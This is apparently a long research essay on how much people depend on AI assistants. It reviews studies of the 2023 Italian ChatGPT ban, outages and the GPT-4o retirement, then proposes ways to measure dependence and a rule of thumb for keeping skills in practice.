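On 31 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off Italian users for four weeks. Programmers in nearby countries kept their access, which gave researchers a comparison group. ChatGPT had then been public for only four months and often got code wrong, so the results can't show what losing a current assistant would do.

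Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, used data on 88,022 people in Italy, France and Portugal from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched Italians with similar users in the other two countries and followed them from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Their measure of output combined new projects, saved changes to code and requests to add code to a project. In simplified form, the comparison was:

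(Italy during the ban ÷ Italy before) ÷ (France and Portugal during the ban ÷ France and Portugal before) = 0.936

Italians produced 6.4% less than they would have if their output had tracked their neighbours'. The average includes people who never used ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger. Output fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, but showed no sign of falling among the quarter who had been there longest. Overall output was back to normal four weeks after access returned. Over those four weeks, the newest users' output was still down by about 8.5% on average, though that figure is only borderline significant.

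Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same ban but got quite different results. They compared over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain on four working days before the ban and four after. Overall output didn't change significantly. The share of less experienced users who produced something on a typical day was about 23%, and it rose by about two percentage points because of the ban. Project owners also accepted more of their code. Experienced users may have become slightly slower at closing reported problems.

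Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been wasting time on ChatGPT's mistakes. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. If that's why losing it helped beginners, the benefit should have shrunk as the models improved.

The papers measured different things, since someone can work on more days and still produce less. They also drew the line between beginners and experienced users in different places. But the length of the studies can't explain the whole disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues found a 7.9% fall in the first week. We don't know which paper is more accurate about beginners.

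### How quickly did people find a substitute?

Some Italians seem to have started looking for a way back to ChatGPT within days of losing access. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden rise in Google searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

To check whether VPNs had distorted their results, Bonabi and colleagues looked at the first week alone, assuming few people would have used one by then. If people were already getting round the ban, that check doesn't work, and the true effect of losing ChatGPT may have been larger than they estimated.

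It is less clear whether people switched to other AI tools. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were available during the ban, while Bonabi and colleagues say that Bard reached Europe only in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, was available throughout. Output fell by similar amounts in projects whose programming languages Copilot supported (5.2%) and those whose languages it didn't (8.5%), so Bonabi and colleagues found no evidence that many people switched to it. The fall was smaller for supported languages, as we would expect if some people had switched, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether they did.

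The gap did not close week by week, as we would expect if people had gradually adapted. It fell from 7.9% to 2.9% and then 0.7%, but rose to 7.4% in the fourth week.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023) that shares in Italian companies with more exposure to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in companies with less. This gap reflects what investors expected, which may have had little to do with how much work people got done.

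### Hours and days without AI

Short outages are useful to researchers because they happen at unpredictable times. Researchers at Singapore Management University found eight ChatGPT outages during US stock-market hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted about two hours on average, and trading volume fell significantly during them. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by He, found that small investors' trading volume, measured in five-minute intervals, was 5.6% lower during outages.

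These results suggest that some people were using ChatGPT to decide what to buy or sell, but they don't show that those people couldn't decide without it. An investor who expects ChatGPT to be back soon may reasonably wait, and trading less doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions.

In the diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days, then analysed diaries and interviews from ten of them. Participants went back to search engines at once but found them tiring. Some put tasks off until the study ended or dropped them altogether. One participant, who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor, decided that they didn't have to be perfect.

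Some participants also asked other people instead of the AI, but several were reluctant to. One was afraid of seeming too lazy to search. Two of those who asked found people more helpful than the AI. Participants often underestimated how long a job would take without help.

Everyone in this study had volunteered and knew it would last only four days, so they could postpone work with little trouble. One student said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, had a similar problem with a study of experienced programmers, significantly more of whom declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Like Zhao's experiment, both studies probably missed the people who would struggle most, but a ban or an outage affects them too.

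### Grieving for a model that left its notes behind

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, one student said the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), which quotes the student, analyzes 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of protest under the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work.

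Only 6.3% of the posts both expressed attachment and mentioned dependence for work. By subtraction, about 21% expressed only attachment and about 7% mentioned only dependence for work, so nearly half of the posts about work also expressed attachment. The posts came from just 381 accounts, though, and people who protest under a hashtag aren't typical users. They also wrote for an audience, which might have made some of them exaggerate.

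The change of model didn't in itself erase anyone's notes or chats. GPT-5 was roughly in the position of the newcomer in the instant-message experiment, who had the same instructions as the person who had left. People lost GPT-4o's way of responding and the methods they had built around it. Users described learning its quirks and developing prompts that suited it, and one called the sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Losing a working arrangement like this is different from grieving for GPT-4o, and some people may have experienced only one of the two.

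People may also have been wrong about what had changed. Users called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared the models clinically and concluded that the change was not in empathy. The users may still have been right that they had lost something they valued, such as a familiar tone.

The changes to Replika, an app that provides AI companions, are clearer evidence that people can grieve without losing any stored information. In 2023, the company removed erotic role-play. In a study that Lai summarises, users felt that their companion had died and that the company had betrayed them, even though the app was still running and the company had only changed how the companion behaved.

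Banks found that when another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, users who thought of their companion as something that could be moved tried to "reincarnate" it on a different service. Others believed it belonged to that one app and mourned it as dead.

None of these studies tested what people could remember or do before and after the change. They are good evidence that some people grieve over an AI system, but they can't show how much knowledge or ability anyone lost.

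### What Tom could take with him

Suppose Tom wants to move from ChatGPT to another assistant. He can take most of what exists as text:

- **Chat history.** Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to export chats from ChatGPT or Claude and upload the file to Gemini. The process can take up to a day.
- **Saved facts.** Gemini can import these too. Anthropic lets users bring memories from other providers into Claude on every plan, including the free one, and export Claude's memories as a backup or to use elsewhere.
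- **Instructions.** Tom can copy and paste them, but a different model may not follow them in the same way.
- **Files.** Tom can upload them again if he has kept the originals or can still download them.

An imported fact, like any stored fact, may still not come up when Tom needs it. The saved facts may also not be the ones he would have chosen, since *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT determined what went into its memory far more than its users did.

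Timing is a bigger problem, because these tools are good for someone who decides to leave but much less useful to someone who has already lost access. To export anything, Tom has to sign in to the old service, and the download link goes to the email address on that account. If his employer has closed his work account, he probably can't sign in or receive the link.

Part of what made the old assistant useful was never in its store, because it was what Tom had learned about using it. He learned to ask for a table when he wants a short answer, and to check its dates but not its sums. He keeps these habits when he moves, but they may be wrong for the new assistant. If it gets dates right but makes mistakes in sums, he will go on checking the wrong thing, just as Ana and Ben went on sending the invoices to Dev.

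The old model also drew conclusions that it never wrote down. When Tom called a draft "fine", it may have inferred that he didn't like it and offered another version. No saved note records that inference. The old chats contain the evidence for it, but another model may read them differently. Wu similarly argues that when a model is retired, the practices people built around it may not transfer to another model that can do the same tasks.

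### What companies and the law promise

Anthropic accepts in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that retiring a model has costs even when the new one is better. The company's main promise, quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*, is to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview models before retiring them. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first to go through the whole process (Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*).

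For most users, this promise has little practical value so far. Anthropic still has the weights of a retired model, but users can't run them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says only that the company hopes to make past models available again at some point. Anthropic says it doesn't keep them all available because the cost and complexity of doing so grow roughly in line with the number of models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praises the commitments as going further than anything he has seen from other AI labs, but thinks the main remaining task is to find a practical way to keep some access to old models.

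Developers who build on a model can sometimes use a dated version that doesn't change, but not every update is available this way. Wu notes that OpenAI's last fixed version of GPT-4o for developers dates from November 2024, so there is no fixed version of the later GPT-4o that many protesters had been using.

European law gives people stronger rights over their data than over models. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain their personal data in a computer-readable form and have it sent directly to another company where that is technically possible. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) illustrates the conditions with an imaginary customer, Sofia, who is leaving a fitness app and wants her workout logs, along with the heart rates and running routes the app recorded from her watch. The data must be about her, and the company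 must process it automatically, on the basis of her consent or a contract with her.

The app has also used its own algorithms to calculate how ready she is to train. Article 20 covers data that a person has "provided", and European regulators take this to include what a service observes but not what it infers. Tom's messages to an assistant are clearly covered. It is less clear whether a summary of Tom that software wrote from those messages is covered too, and that summary may be what he would most like to move.

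A right to move data is also of limited use if the other company can't receive it. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) reports that few services have adopted direct transfer, although the EU has since added the Digital Markets Act and the Data Act, and California has similar rights. It also notes that asking for a copy doesn't delete the original, so Tom would have to request deletion separately. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) cites the argument that the right is meaningless if people can't exercise it in practice.

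None of these portability rights would have kept GPT-4o available any longer. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises ordinary users a period when the old and new models are both available, so that they can find out where the new one goes wrong while they can still ask the old one. The export tools and Article 20 would not have recovered Bucher's folders either, because both can only copy data that the company still has.

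## How should dependence on an assistant be measured?

Tom can export his chats and get a fair idea of what he would lose if his account closed. But he can't tell how well he would manage without the assistant from the exported chats, the hours he spends using the assistant, or the quality of the work he does with it.

Hours of use don't show how well a person would manage without an assistant. An accountant might have an assistant fill in spreadsheets for 30 hours a week. She did this work by hand for twenty years and still checks the totals, so without the assistant she would be slower but still competent. Tom, who would be stuck without his assistant, uses it for only an hour each spring to do a tax return, which he has never done alone.

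People also use AI for things they can do themselves. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people simple tasks and let them choose whether to use a chatbot. For some of the easiest, such as adding 27 and 56, between 21% and 54% of people used it. A count of AI use would include these requests, even though they don't show that people had forgotten how to add.

Good performance with an assistant is just as ambiguous. In its logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* used people's speed while AI was available to predict their speed without it. For people who had used the AI, the predictions were about 6% too high on average. After controlling for initial ability and independent effort, the number of times people asked for help didn't predict how much they improved, but people who spent more of their time working on a puzzle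 before asking tended to improve more.

### What the drop consists of

The accounting below is a new proposal and doesn't come from the literature. It needs three scores on the same task:

- **A** is performance with the assistant.
- **U** is unaided performance now.
- **B** is the unaided performance the person would have had now without using the assistant.

The drop on removal is A minus U, and it has two parts:

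A − U = (A − B) + (B − U)

A minus B is the help lost, which is what the assistant added to what the person could have done anyway. B minus U is how much of their own ability the person has lost.

Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment provides two of the three numbers. The control group solved 77% of the final problems, so B is 0.77. People who had just lost the AI solved 71%, so U is 0.71. Nobody had AI for those problems, so A has to be assumed. A value of 0.95 seems reasonable, because the assistant had the solutions to the earlier problems and most people used it.

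0.95 − 0.71 = (0.95 − 0.77) + (0.77 − 0.71)

0.24 = 0.18 + 0.06

On these figures, three-quarters of the drop is help that people would never have had without the assistant. Reporting the full drop of 24 percentage points as damage would make the damage seem four times as large as it was. If A were 0.85, the drop would shrink to 0.14, but the loss of people's own ability would still be 0.06.

That 0.06 is uncertain, since the effect size Liu and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.12. The figure may also include lost effort and missed practice, so "ability" is a loose word for what it measures. These are group averages, so they don't show how much any one person lost.

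The same arithmetic separates the accountant from Tom. The scores here are invented, out of 100, and the translator is someone who has let an assistant do most of her translating for years:

| | Hours a week | A | B | U | Drop on removal | Help lost | Loss of own ability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accountant, spreadsheets | 30 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Tom, tax return | Under 1 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
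| Translator | 10 | 95 | 85 | 60 | 35 | 10 | 25 |

Tom has the largest drop, but the assistant hasn't made him any worse at tax returns. He mainly needs someone else to do them. The translator has more reason to practise than Tom does, despite having a smaller drop.

B in Tom's row is based on the assumption that without an assistant he would have muddled through or paid someone. If he would instead have learned to do the return himself, B might be 75, and 45 of the 60 points would count as loss of his own ability, even though he never had the skill. The result therefore depends heavily on B, which nobody can observe.

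Either part can also be negative. AI slowed people down on the easier tasks in Yu and colleagues' experiments, where they took about 70 seconds with it and 60 without. When someone learns from an assistant, as people apparently did in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, U is higher than B.

### What else is worth measuring

People who lose an assistant can usually turn to something else, so researchers should also measure **performance with a substitute**. If the translator scores 90 with a rival assistant, losing her usual one lowers her score by five points instead of 35, as long as the rival is available. The jeweller whose assistant holds years of notes on stock and clients might do much worse with a rival that has none of them. The substitute should be whatever the person would really use, such as a colleague, a search engine or a folder of papers.

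**Time to recover** distinguishes people who score the same on the first day. Two translators might both score 60, but one is only out of practice and gets back to 85 in a fortnight, while the other needs a year. Researchers could record how many days each person takes to reach B, or whatever standard the job requires.

The last quantity is the **prediction gap**, which is the score a person expects without the assistant minus the score they actually get without it. If the translator expects to score 80 and scores 60, the gap is 20 points. Someone who correctly predicts a large drop can prepare for it, but someone with a large prediction gap may have turned down a backup because they thought they didn't need one.

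### How to estimate what would have happened

Random assignment gives the best estimate of B, because the average score of people who never had the assistant can be used as the estimate. But its accuracy depends on the quality of the control group, and the uneven exclusions in Liu and colleagues' first experiment probably made the estimate too high. People in the control group may also use AI secretly, and few people would agree to go without it for years.

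B also depends on what the control group does instead of using an assistant. Liu and colleagues' control group worked on every problem alone. In ordinary life, someone without an assistant might ask a colleague or use a calculator, and get just as little practice as someone with one. Researchers should therefore say which alternative they are comparing the assistant with.

Another option is to test people before they start using AI and treat that score as B. This works badly if they would have improved without AI. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people who could get AI help cheaply still improved, so comparing them with their own baseline shows no loss. But people with no AI improved by 0.63 more correct objects a minute, so access to cheap AI may have reduced the others' improvement by that much, although the difference is statistically weak. The 75 people who made no AI requests, some of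 them by choice, nearly doubled their speed from 2.03 to 3.86.

A baseline can also lead researchers to overestimate dependence. A man of 75 may do worse than he did at 70 whether or not he has an assistant, and researchers who compared him only with his baseline from five years ago would attribute the whole decline to the assistant. And most people who have relied on AI for years never took a baseline test.

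The remaining option is to compare users with similar people who don't use AI. This can greatly overstate the loss of people's own ability, as Liu and colleagues' data show. People who had the assistant and used it solved about 68% of the final problems, averaged across those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints. People who had it but said they hadn't used it solved 89%. Without a control group, a researcher would have estimated the loss at 21 percentage points. The estimate from random assignment is about six points, or seven if the assistant had no effect on those who ignored it.

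Matching people on the easy test at the start might not have helped, because that test largely didn't measure whatever made the non-users better at the end. The researchers in Tromsø had a similar problem with widowed people, and needed scores from before the spouse's death to solve it. Now that more than a billion people use AI, those who avoid it are also likely to be unusual in ways that researchers haven't thought to record.

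Even measuring how much performance drops when the assistant is removed requires a fair comparison. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* includes a reanalysis of data on 181 university students, who scored much higher on assignments they could do with AI than on supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap can't be attributed to AI.

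### Questionnaires about shared memory

Testing people is expensive, and most researchers have used questionnaires instead. In *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*, Lewis (2003) developed a 15-item questionnaire for work teams, covering specialisation, credibility and coordination. Lewis tried it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 teams of business students doing consulting projects and 27 teams at technology companies.

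Hewitt and Roberts (2015), in *Transactive memory systems scale for couples*, reworded an earlier scale for romantic partners. People rate statements such as "I have a lot of faith in my partner's expertise" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The answers of 397 people fell into the expected three groups, and people who answered again two weeks later gave similar answers. Scores on all three parts correlated modestly (about 0.3) with a separate measure of whether couples knew each other's talents.

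The evidence for the specialisation part is weaker than it looks. Scores on that part were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04) to how readily people assigned subjects to their partner on a questionnaire from Wegner and colleagues' 1991 study. Hewitt and Roberts suspect that the listed subjects didn't suit every couple. They may be right, but who handles which subject is central to the theory. The participants were 26 on average, and few of their partners took part, so one partner's account could rarely be checked against the other's.

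The larger problem is that no item covers what would happen if the partner left. A high score could mean that Tom could not manage without Ruth, or that they have a sensible arrangement and keep their account numbers in a folder. Harris and colleagues used this scale with the bereaved Danes.

In *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) gave 891 students in the United States and Türkiye a version of this approach adapted to AI, with added questions about people's familiarity with AI and their own ability to think and remember. Students who divided and coordinated work with AI, and those who reworked its output, were more likely to report thinking critically. But the study measured critical thinking with a single yes-or-no question about whether students had ever done it on the task, so those who did it once would give the same answer as those who did it all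 the time.

Credibility is also harder to interpret when the partner is a machine. In a good team, people trust each other's knowledge and don't waste time checking it. A student who never checks an assistant may trust it just as much but simply be careless. *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026) sensibly scores credibility, including whether students see a need to check the AI's output, separately from the division of labour. Neither score measures whether the assistant holds the information the student has left to it.

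The Everyday Memory Questionnaire, which Harris and colleagues also used in Aarhus, has 13 items on lapses such as "Forgetting to tell somebody something important". People report how often each lapse happens, from once a month or less to at least once a day. The items are very consistent with one another (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But the questionnaire could miss someone who remembers everything except what they left to an assistant. Someone whose assistant sends good reminders might also report few lapses until they lose the assistant.

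### Questionnaires about dependence on AI

Several newer scales are about dependence itself. Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-D12*, separate reliance on AI for decisions and tasks from treating it as a companion. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, drew partly on phone-addiction questionnaires. Goh (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence dependency*, developed a third. A Chinese version of Goh's scale supplied the last item in the table, which comes from *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI*, a survey of 1,869 students:

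| Scale | Tested on | What it covers | An item |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-D12 | 526 people in the UK | Instrumental and relationship dependency | "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy" |
| AIDep-22 | Two samples of 400 Chinese students | Emotional, functional and cognitive dependence, and loss of control | "I would feel anxious and frustrated if I couldn't use AI for my studies" (from the first draft) |
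| Generative AI Dependency Scale | 1,223 people in the US and Singapore | Preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal | "I get frustrated or irritable when I am unable to use generative AI" |

These questionnaires are decent by the usual statistical standards. People answer related items consistently, and Goh found that scores stayed fairly stable when people retook the test. But consistency only shows that the items measure the same thing, which could be enthusiasm for AI rather than dependence on it.

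Researchers have mostly interpreted the scores by comparing them with other questionnaires. In Yankouskaya and colleagues' study, instrumental dependency rose with trust in AI, acceptance of AI and internet addiction. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) also relies on such correlations. Wu and colleagues compared their scale with students' confidence in their academic abilities and their self-reported AI use.

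Goh reported a more relevant finding, that people with higher scores also performed worse on tasks and had more lapses of memory and attention. But this correlation can't show whether dependence caused these problems or people who already had them relied on AI more. The critical review *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* concludes that these scales need more evidence from objective outcomes, and that researchers still don't agree on what they are measuring.

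The first draft of LLM-D12 included an item about whether people would perform just as well without the AI. Yankouskaya and colleagues removed it, along with six others worded so that agreement meant less dependence, because people with higher overall scores didn't answer these items consistently. That was a reasonable statistical decision, but it removed the item closest to measuring unaided performance. One remaining item is about turning to AI for decisions "even when I can make them myself with some effort". The accountant could truthfully agree with that, which would raise her dependency score.

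None of these scales can supply B or U, but they could all still help find people who feel distressed or unable to stop using the assistant, which matters even if those people would perform well without it.

### Measures of reliance on wrong advice

A different group of measures records what people do when AI gives them advice. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, review several of them. Accepting a wrong answer counts as overreliance, and rejecting a right one counts as underreliance. The switch fraction records how often people change their answer to match the AI's. Weight of advice measures how far they move towards it:

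weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If Tom thinks a repair should cost £200, the assistant suggests £300 and he settles on £275, the weight he gives its advice is 75 ÷ 100, or 0.75.

These measures have the advantage of recording behaviour, and they matter a great deal for safety. But they show how well someone uses an assistant, not how they would cope without one. An editor may catch every mistake in an assistant's drafts yet be unable to write one herself. Another person may accept a wrong sum out of laziness when they could easily have worked it out. The measures will also become harder to use as assistants improve, because researchers need mistakes to test people with.

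### Can people feel how much they hand over?

*The give-up reflex*, a page of workplace training on AI, says a May 2026 study found that people can't feel how much they offload. The evidence in that study, *Offloading Score*, is more limited than this claim suggests.

Padmakumar and colleagues recorded the screens and keystrokes of 40 freelance programmers who were building small web applications with whatever AI tools they liked. Software divided each recording into steps. For every step that involved AI, a language model then wrote out the steps an average person would have needed without it. The score is the share of steps that the AI saved:

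offloading score = (steps without AI − steps with AI) ÷ steps without AI

A job that took 90 steps with AI and would have taken 150 without it scores 0.4, because the AI saved 60 of the 150 steps. Half the programmers had one hour and half had four, because earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure. The average score was 0.45 in the one-hour group and 0.31 in the four-hour group. The groups did not differ reliably in the number of requests they made to the AI, the share of time they spent using it or the share of its code they kept.

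Self-reports didn't either, but in that comparison people were reporting how demanding the work felt. Programmers with an hour to finish might find the work just as tiring as those with four, however much they hand over. When the researchers asked people how they had divided the thinking with the tool, their answers correlated with the offloading score at 0.23. With 40 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5, so people may have no sense of how much they offload, or a moderately good one.

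The score doesn't measure dependence either, because it compares each person with an imaginary average worker, so an expert and a beginner who hand over the same steps get the same score. Across all participants, the score barely predicted how well people understood the code they had submitted (a correlation of −0.15). The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when Padmakumar and colleagues left out 11 people with fairly high scores and good understanding, but removing people who don't fit a trend usually makes it look stronger. Some of those 11 said they had used the AI for features they didn't know how to build, and they may have learned from it.

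Yu and colleagues found a clearer mismatch. People said they would use AI for 33% of the simple tasks, but others who did the tasks used it for 47%. The first group also expected AI to save 56 seconds a task, but it saved about eight. Because different people made the predictions and did the tasks, the results show that a group can be wrong on average, but not how wrong any individual is. The 33% also comes from a question about how people would prefer to do a task, which isn't quite a prediction.

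More encouragingly, people in the same study predicted that the tasks would take 99 seconds without AI, and the tasks took 94. At least for simple tasks, people seem to have a fair idea of how fast they are alone, even if they are too optimistic about AI.

To measure the prediction gap properly, researchers have to ask each person for a forecast and then test that same person. Making the forecast might change the result, because someone who has just predicted a high score may try harder to achieve it. Researchers could check for this by asking only a random half of the participants for a forecast. They should also ask about particular tasks, since general questions missed much of how long-married couples relied on each other.

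### What assistant companies could learn from their logs

A company that runs an assistant has some of the data that researchers lack. It could measure which tasks people bring, how often they return, whether they try a problem before asking, and whether they want an explanation or a finished answer. It could also count how often a reply draws on stored user memory. After an outage, it could see which tasks people had put off until the service came back.

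Companies have started to measure the simpler parts of dependence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an Anthropic analysis of 574,740 student conversations. In nearly half of them, the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further discussion. But software that sorts conversations can make mistakes. In a pilot for the same paper, Fan tried to classify job tasks by the verb at the start of each description. Two people who read the full descriptions agreed well with each other (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only moderately with the verb method (0.49).

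Logs can't show U. Suppose a user asks for help with spreadsheets every day for a year and then stops. She may have learned to do them herself, changed jobs, given up or switched to another assistant, and the log would look the same in each case. The log also doesn't show what she could do before she signed up, or what she would have learned without the assistant.

A company could measure dependence better by offering volunteers a short test without AI and, with their consent, linking the results to their logs. It could also randomly vary whether the assistant starts with hints or answers, then compare the test results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* notes that the main assistants already have learning modes, but finds no public evaluation, up to mid-2026, of whether any of these modes helps people learn.

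Some other services have built-in tests, such as competitive programming sites, where people earn ratings in contests. Researchers can compare how people practise on these sites with how much they improve. Yao used such data to study people whose practice showed signs of heavy reliance on AI. They improved less if they used AI as a substitute for their own work, but not if they used it to complement that work. People choose how to practise, so this correlation doesn't establish that their use of AI caused the difference, but researchers couldn't find even a correlation from an ordinary assistant's logs.

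### A study that could run for years

No study has yet tracked how well people perform unaided over years of relying on an assistant. A workable study might start at a large insurer that is about to let its staff use an assistant for claims letters. Thousands of workers who have never used AI would be hard to find, but it would be easier to find people who still do a particular job without it.

The insurer would introduce the assistant to teams in random order over 18 months, and the researchers would estimate B for that period from the teams still waiting. Once every team had the assistant, the researchers could randomly ask some to do their letters without it one week in eight. This would compare heavy reliance with somewhat lighter reliance. It is less informative than a comparison with no reliance, but more people would agree to it.

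The tests should cover three kinds of material. The first is the skill itself, such as deciding a claim and explaining the decision, including in some unfamiliar cases. The second is specific knowledge that people may have left to the assistant, such as a regular client's terms and where to find them. The third is work that the assistant never helps with. If people got worse at that too, the cause would probably be something general, such as ageing or a bad year at the company.

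At each round, a participant would:

1. predict how well they would do without the assistant;
2. do one set of cases with their usual assistant;
3. do an equally hard set without it;
4. do another with a substitute, such as the same model without its stored memory, or the help of a colleague.

The last three would come in random order, so that tiredness or practice didn't favour one of them. Half the participants would earn a bonus for correct answers. If people who had lost the assistant did much better with the bonus, at least some of their difficulty came from a lack of effort.

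Some unaided tests should come with a week's notice and others with none. A scheduled test shows what people can do after a chance to revise, as they might before a planned change of assistant. An unannounced test is more like an outage. Dupre and Ball's students were unprepared in much the same way when reminders were missing, so scheduled tests alone could make people look better prepared than they are. Participants could agree at the start that a surprise test might come at any time in a given month.

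Tests at the start, after three, six and twelve months, and then once a year would show whether a loss builds up or levels off. After some of these tests, a small group would go without the assistant for two weeks and take short tests on days 1, 4, 7 and 14 to measure recovery. Frequent testing might itself maintain people's skills by giving them practice, so some participants should take only the first and last tests. The researchers would also have to record every change of model, because a better assistant raises A and so increases the drop when it is removed, even if nobody has become less able.

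The sample would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a simple comparison needs about 390 people in each group, or about 1,570 for a difference of 0.1. If three in ten people dropped out, the study would have to start with about 1,100 people in total for the larger difference and 4,500 for the smaller. It would need even more because colleagues in the same team tend to resemble each other. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also concludes that studies of this kind need thousands of participants.

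People who refuse to take part may be the ones who would struggle most, as in Zhao's experiment and METR's study. The researchers should ask them why they refused and offer them a version with a single ten-minute test.

For employees' consent to be meaningful, they should be able to refuse to take part, or leave, without their manager finding out. The company should see only results for large groups, since it could otherwise use low scores on unaided work to decide whom to dismiss. The paper proposes similar rules for students, including a time limit on keeping the data, and warns that software may misread the effort of people who are disabled or working in a second language.

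The unaided cases should be copies of old claims, so that mistakes don't harm customers. Anyone who uses the assistant because of a disability should be able to keep it, or an equivalent, throughout. Before switching anything off, the researchers should back up each person's stored user memory and check that they can restore it.

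## When is it reasonable to depend on an assistant?

Tom could know exactly how much he depends on his assistant and still not know whether to do anything about it. He would do much worse on his tax return without it, but that alone isn't a reason to depend on it less, just as most people would do badly without their dentist but don't need to learn dentistry.

### The case for relaxing

People have always relied on things outside their own heads. Plato condemned writing for much the same reasons that people now criticise AI, but Margondai and colleagues point out that few people think literacy has made humans worse at thinking. Someone who can read probably knows less poetry by heart than a bard did, but can look up far more than any bard could learn. People also rely on each other, and sharing memory saves them effort only because they specialise, as Ruth and Tom do.

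The best evidence about a machine taking over a mental skill comes from pocket calculators. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, one of 79 classroom studies (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) and one of 54 (Ellington, 2003). The studies compared pupils who used calculators in mathematics lessons with pupils who learned the same material without them. The first group kept their calculators for the test in some studies but not in others.

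Pupils who had used calculators in lessons scored 0.43 standard deviations higher on computation when they kept the calculators for the test, averaged over 13 studies. In the 15 studies that took the calculators away, the difference was 0.03 and not statistically significant. So the pupils lost most of the advantage without the calculator, but using one had not made their own arithmetic worse. Hembree and Dessart found that pupils of average ability became better at sums on paper, while stronger and weaker pupils neither gained nor lost.

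The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten in the US), where average pupils who had used calculators did worse at sums on paper. Fewer than a fifth of Ellington's studies covered that grade or younger ones, so there is the least evidence for the years when children first learn arithmetic.

*Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2017) reviewed this research for English schools and concluded that calculators do not generally harm pupils' arithmetic. It recommends that primary pupils not use calculators every day and that older pupils have freer access. The best results came when teachers used calculators as part of teaching mental arithmetic. Those pupils got better at calculating by themselves and came to use the calculator less.

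### Why an assistant might be different

A child with a calculator still has to decide which numbers to multiply, but an assistant can make that decision too, explain the answer and check it. Margondai and colleagues suggest this may be why the effects of generative AI differ from those of older tools, which took over storage and calculation but left people to put their thoughts together. They treat this as a hypothesis with only weak early support.

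*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who depend on an assistant could lose a skill along with the judgement they need to notice mistakes in it. It adds that people who step in only when something goes badly wrong may handle it poorly because they no longer do the routine work. There is some evidence for this from aviation. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots who relied on automation largely kept their manual skills but got worse at tracking the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

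The other difference is that many people can lose an assistant at once. If Tom's calculator breaks, he can borrow one, and if Ruth dies, his neighbours still have their spouses, and some of them understand insurance. But an outage can affect Tom, his neighbours and his colleagues on the same afternoon, and four of the main assistants have failed together before.

Despite both points, the calculator evidence is still good reason to doubt that relying on a machine must weaken a skill. But teachers decided when those pupils could use calculators, while most adults decide for themselves when to use an assistant.

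### A rule of thumb

The following rule is a simplification. Keep a skill in practice if:

p × h > c

Here p is the chance of being without the assistant's help over the next year, h is the harm that practising would prevent if that happened, and c is the time and money a year's practice takes. Some harm might happen even with practice, so h excludes it.

Suppose Tom's assistant reminds him of friends' birthdays, and could also tell him whether someone's symptoms look like a stroke. All the numbers are invented, and he values his time at £20 an hour:

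| | Birthdays | Signs of a stroke |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of being without help (p) | 0.3 | 0.005 |
| Harm that practice would prevent (h) | £40 | £100,000 |
| Expected harm (p × h) | £12 | £500 |
| Cost of a year's practice (c) | £100 | £40 |
| Worth practising? | No | Yes |

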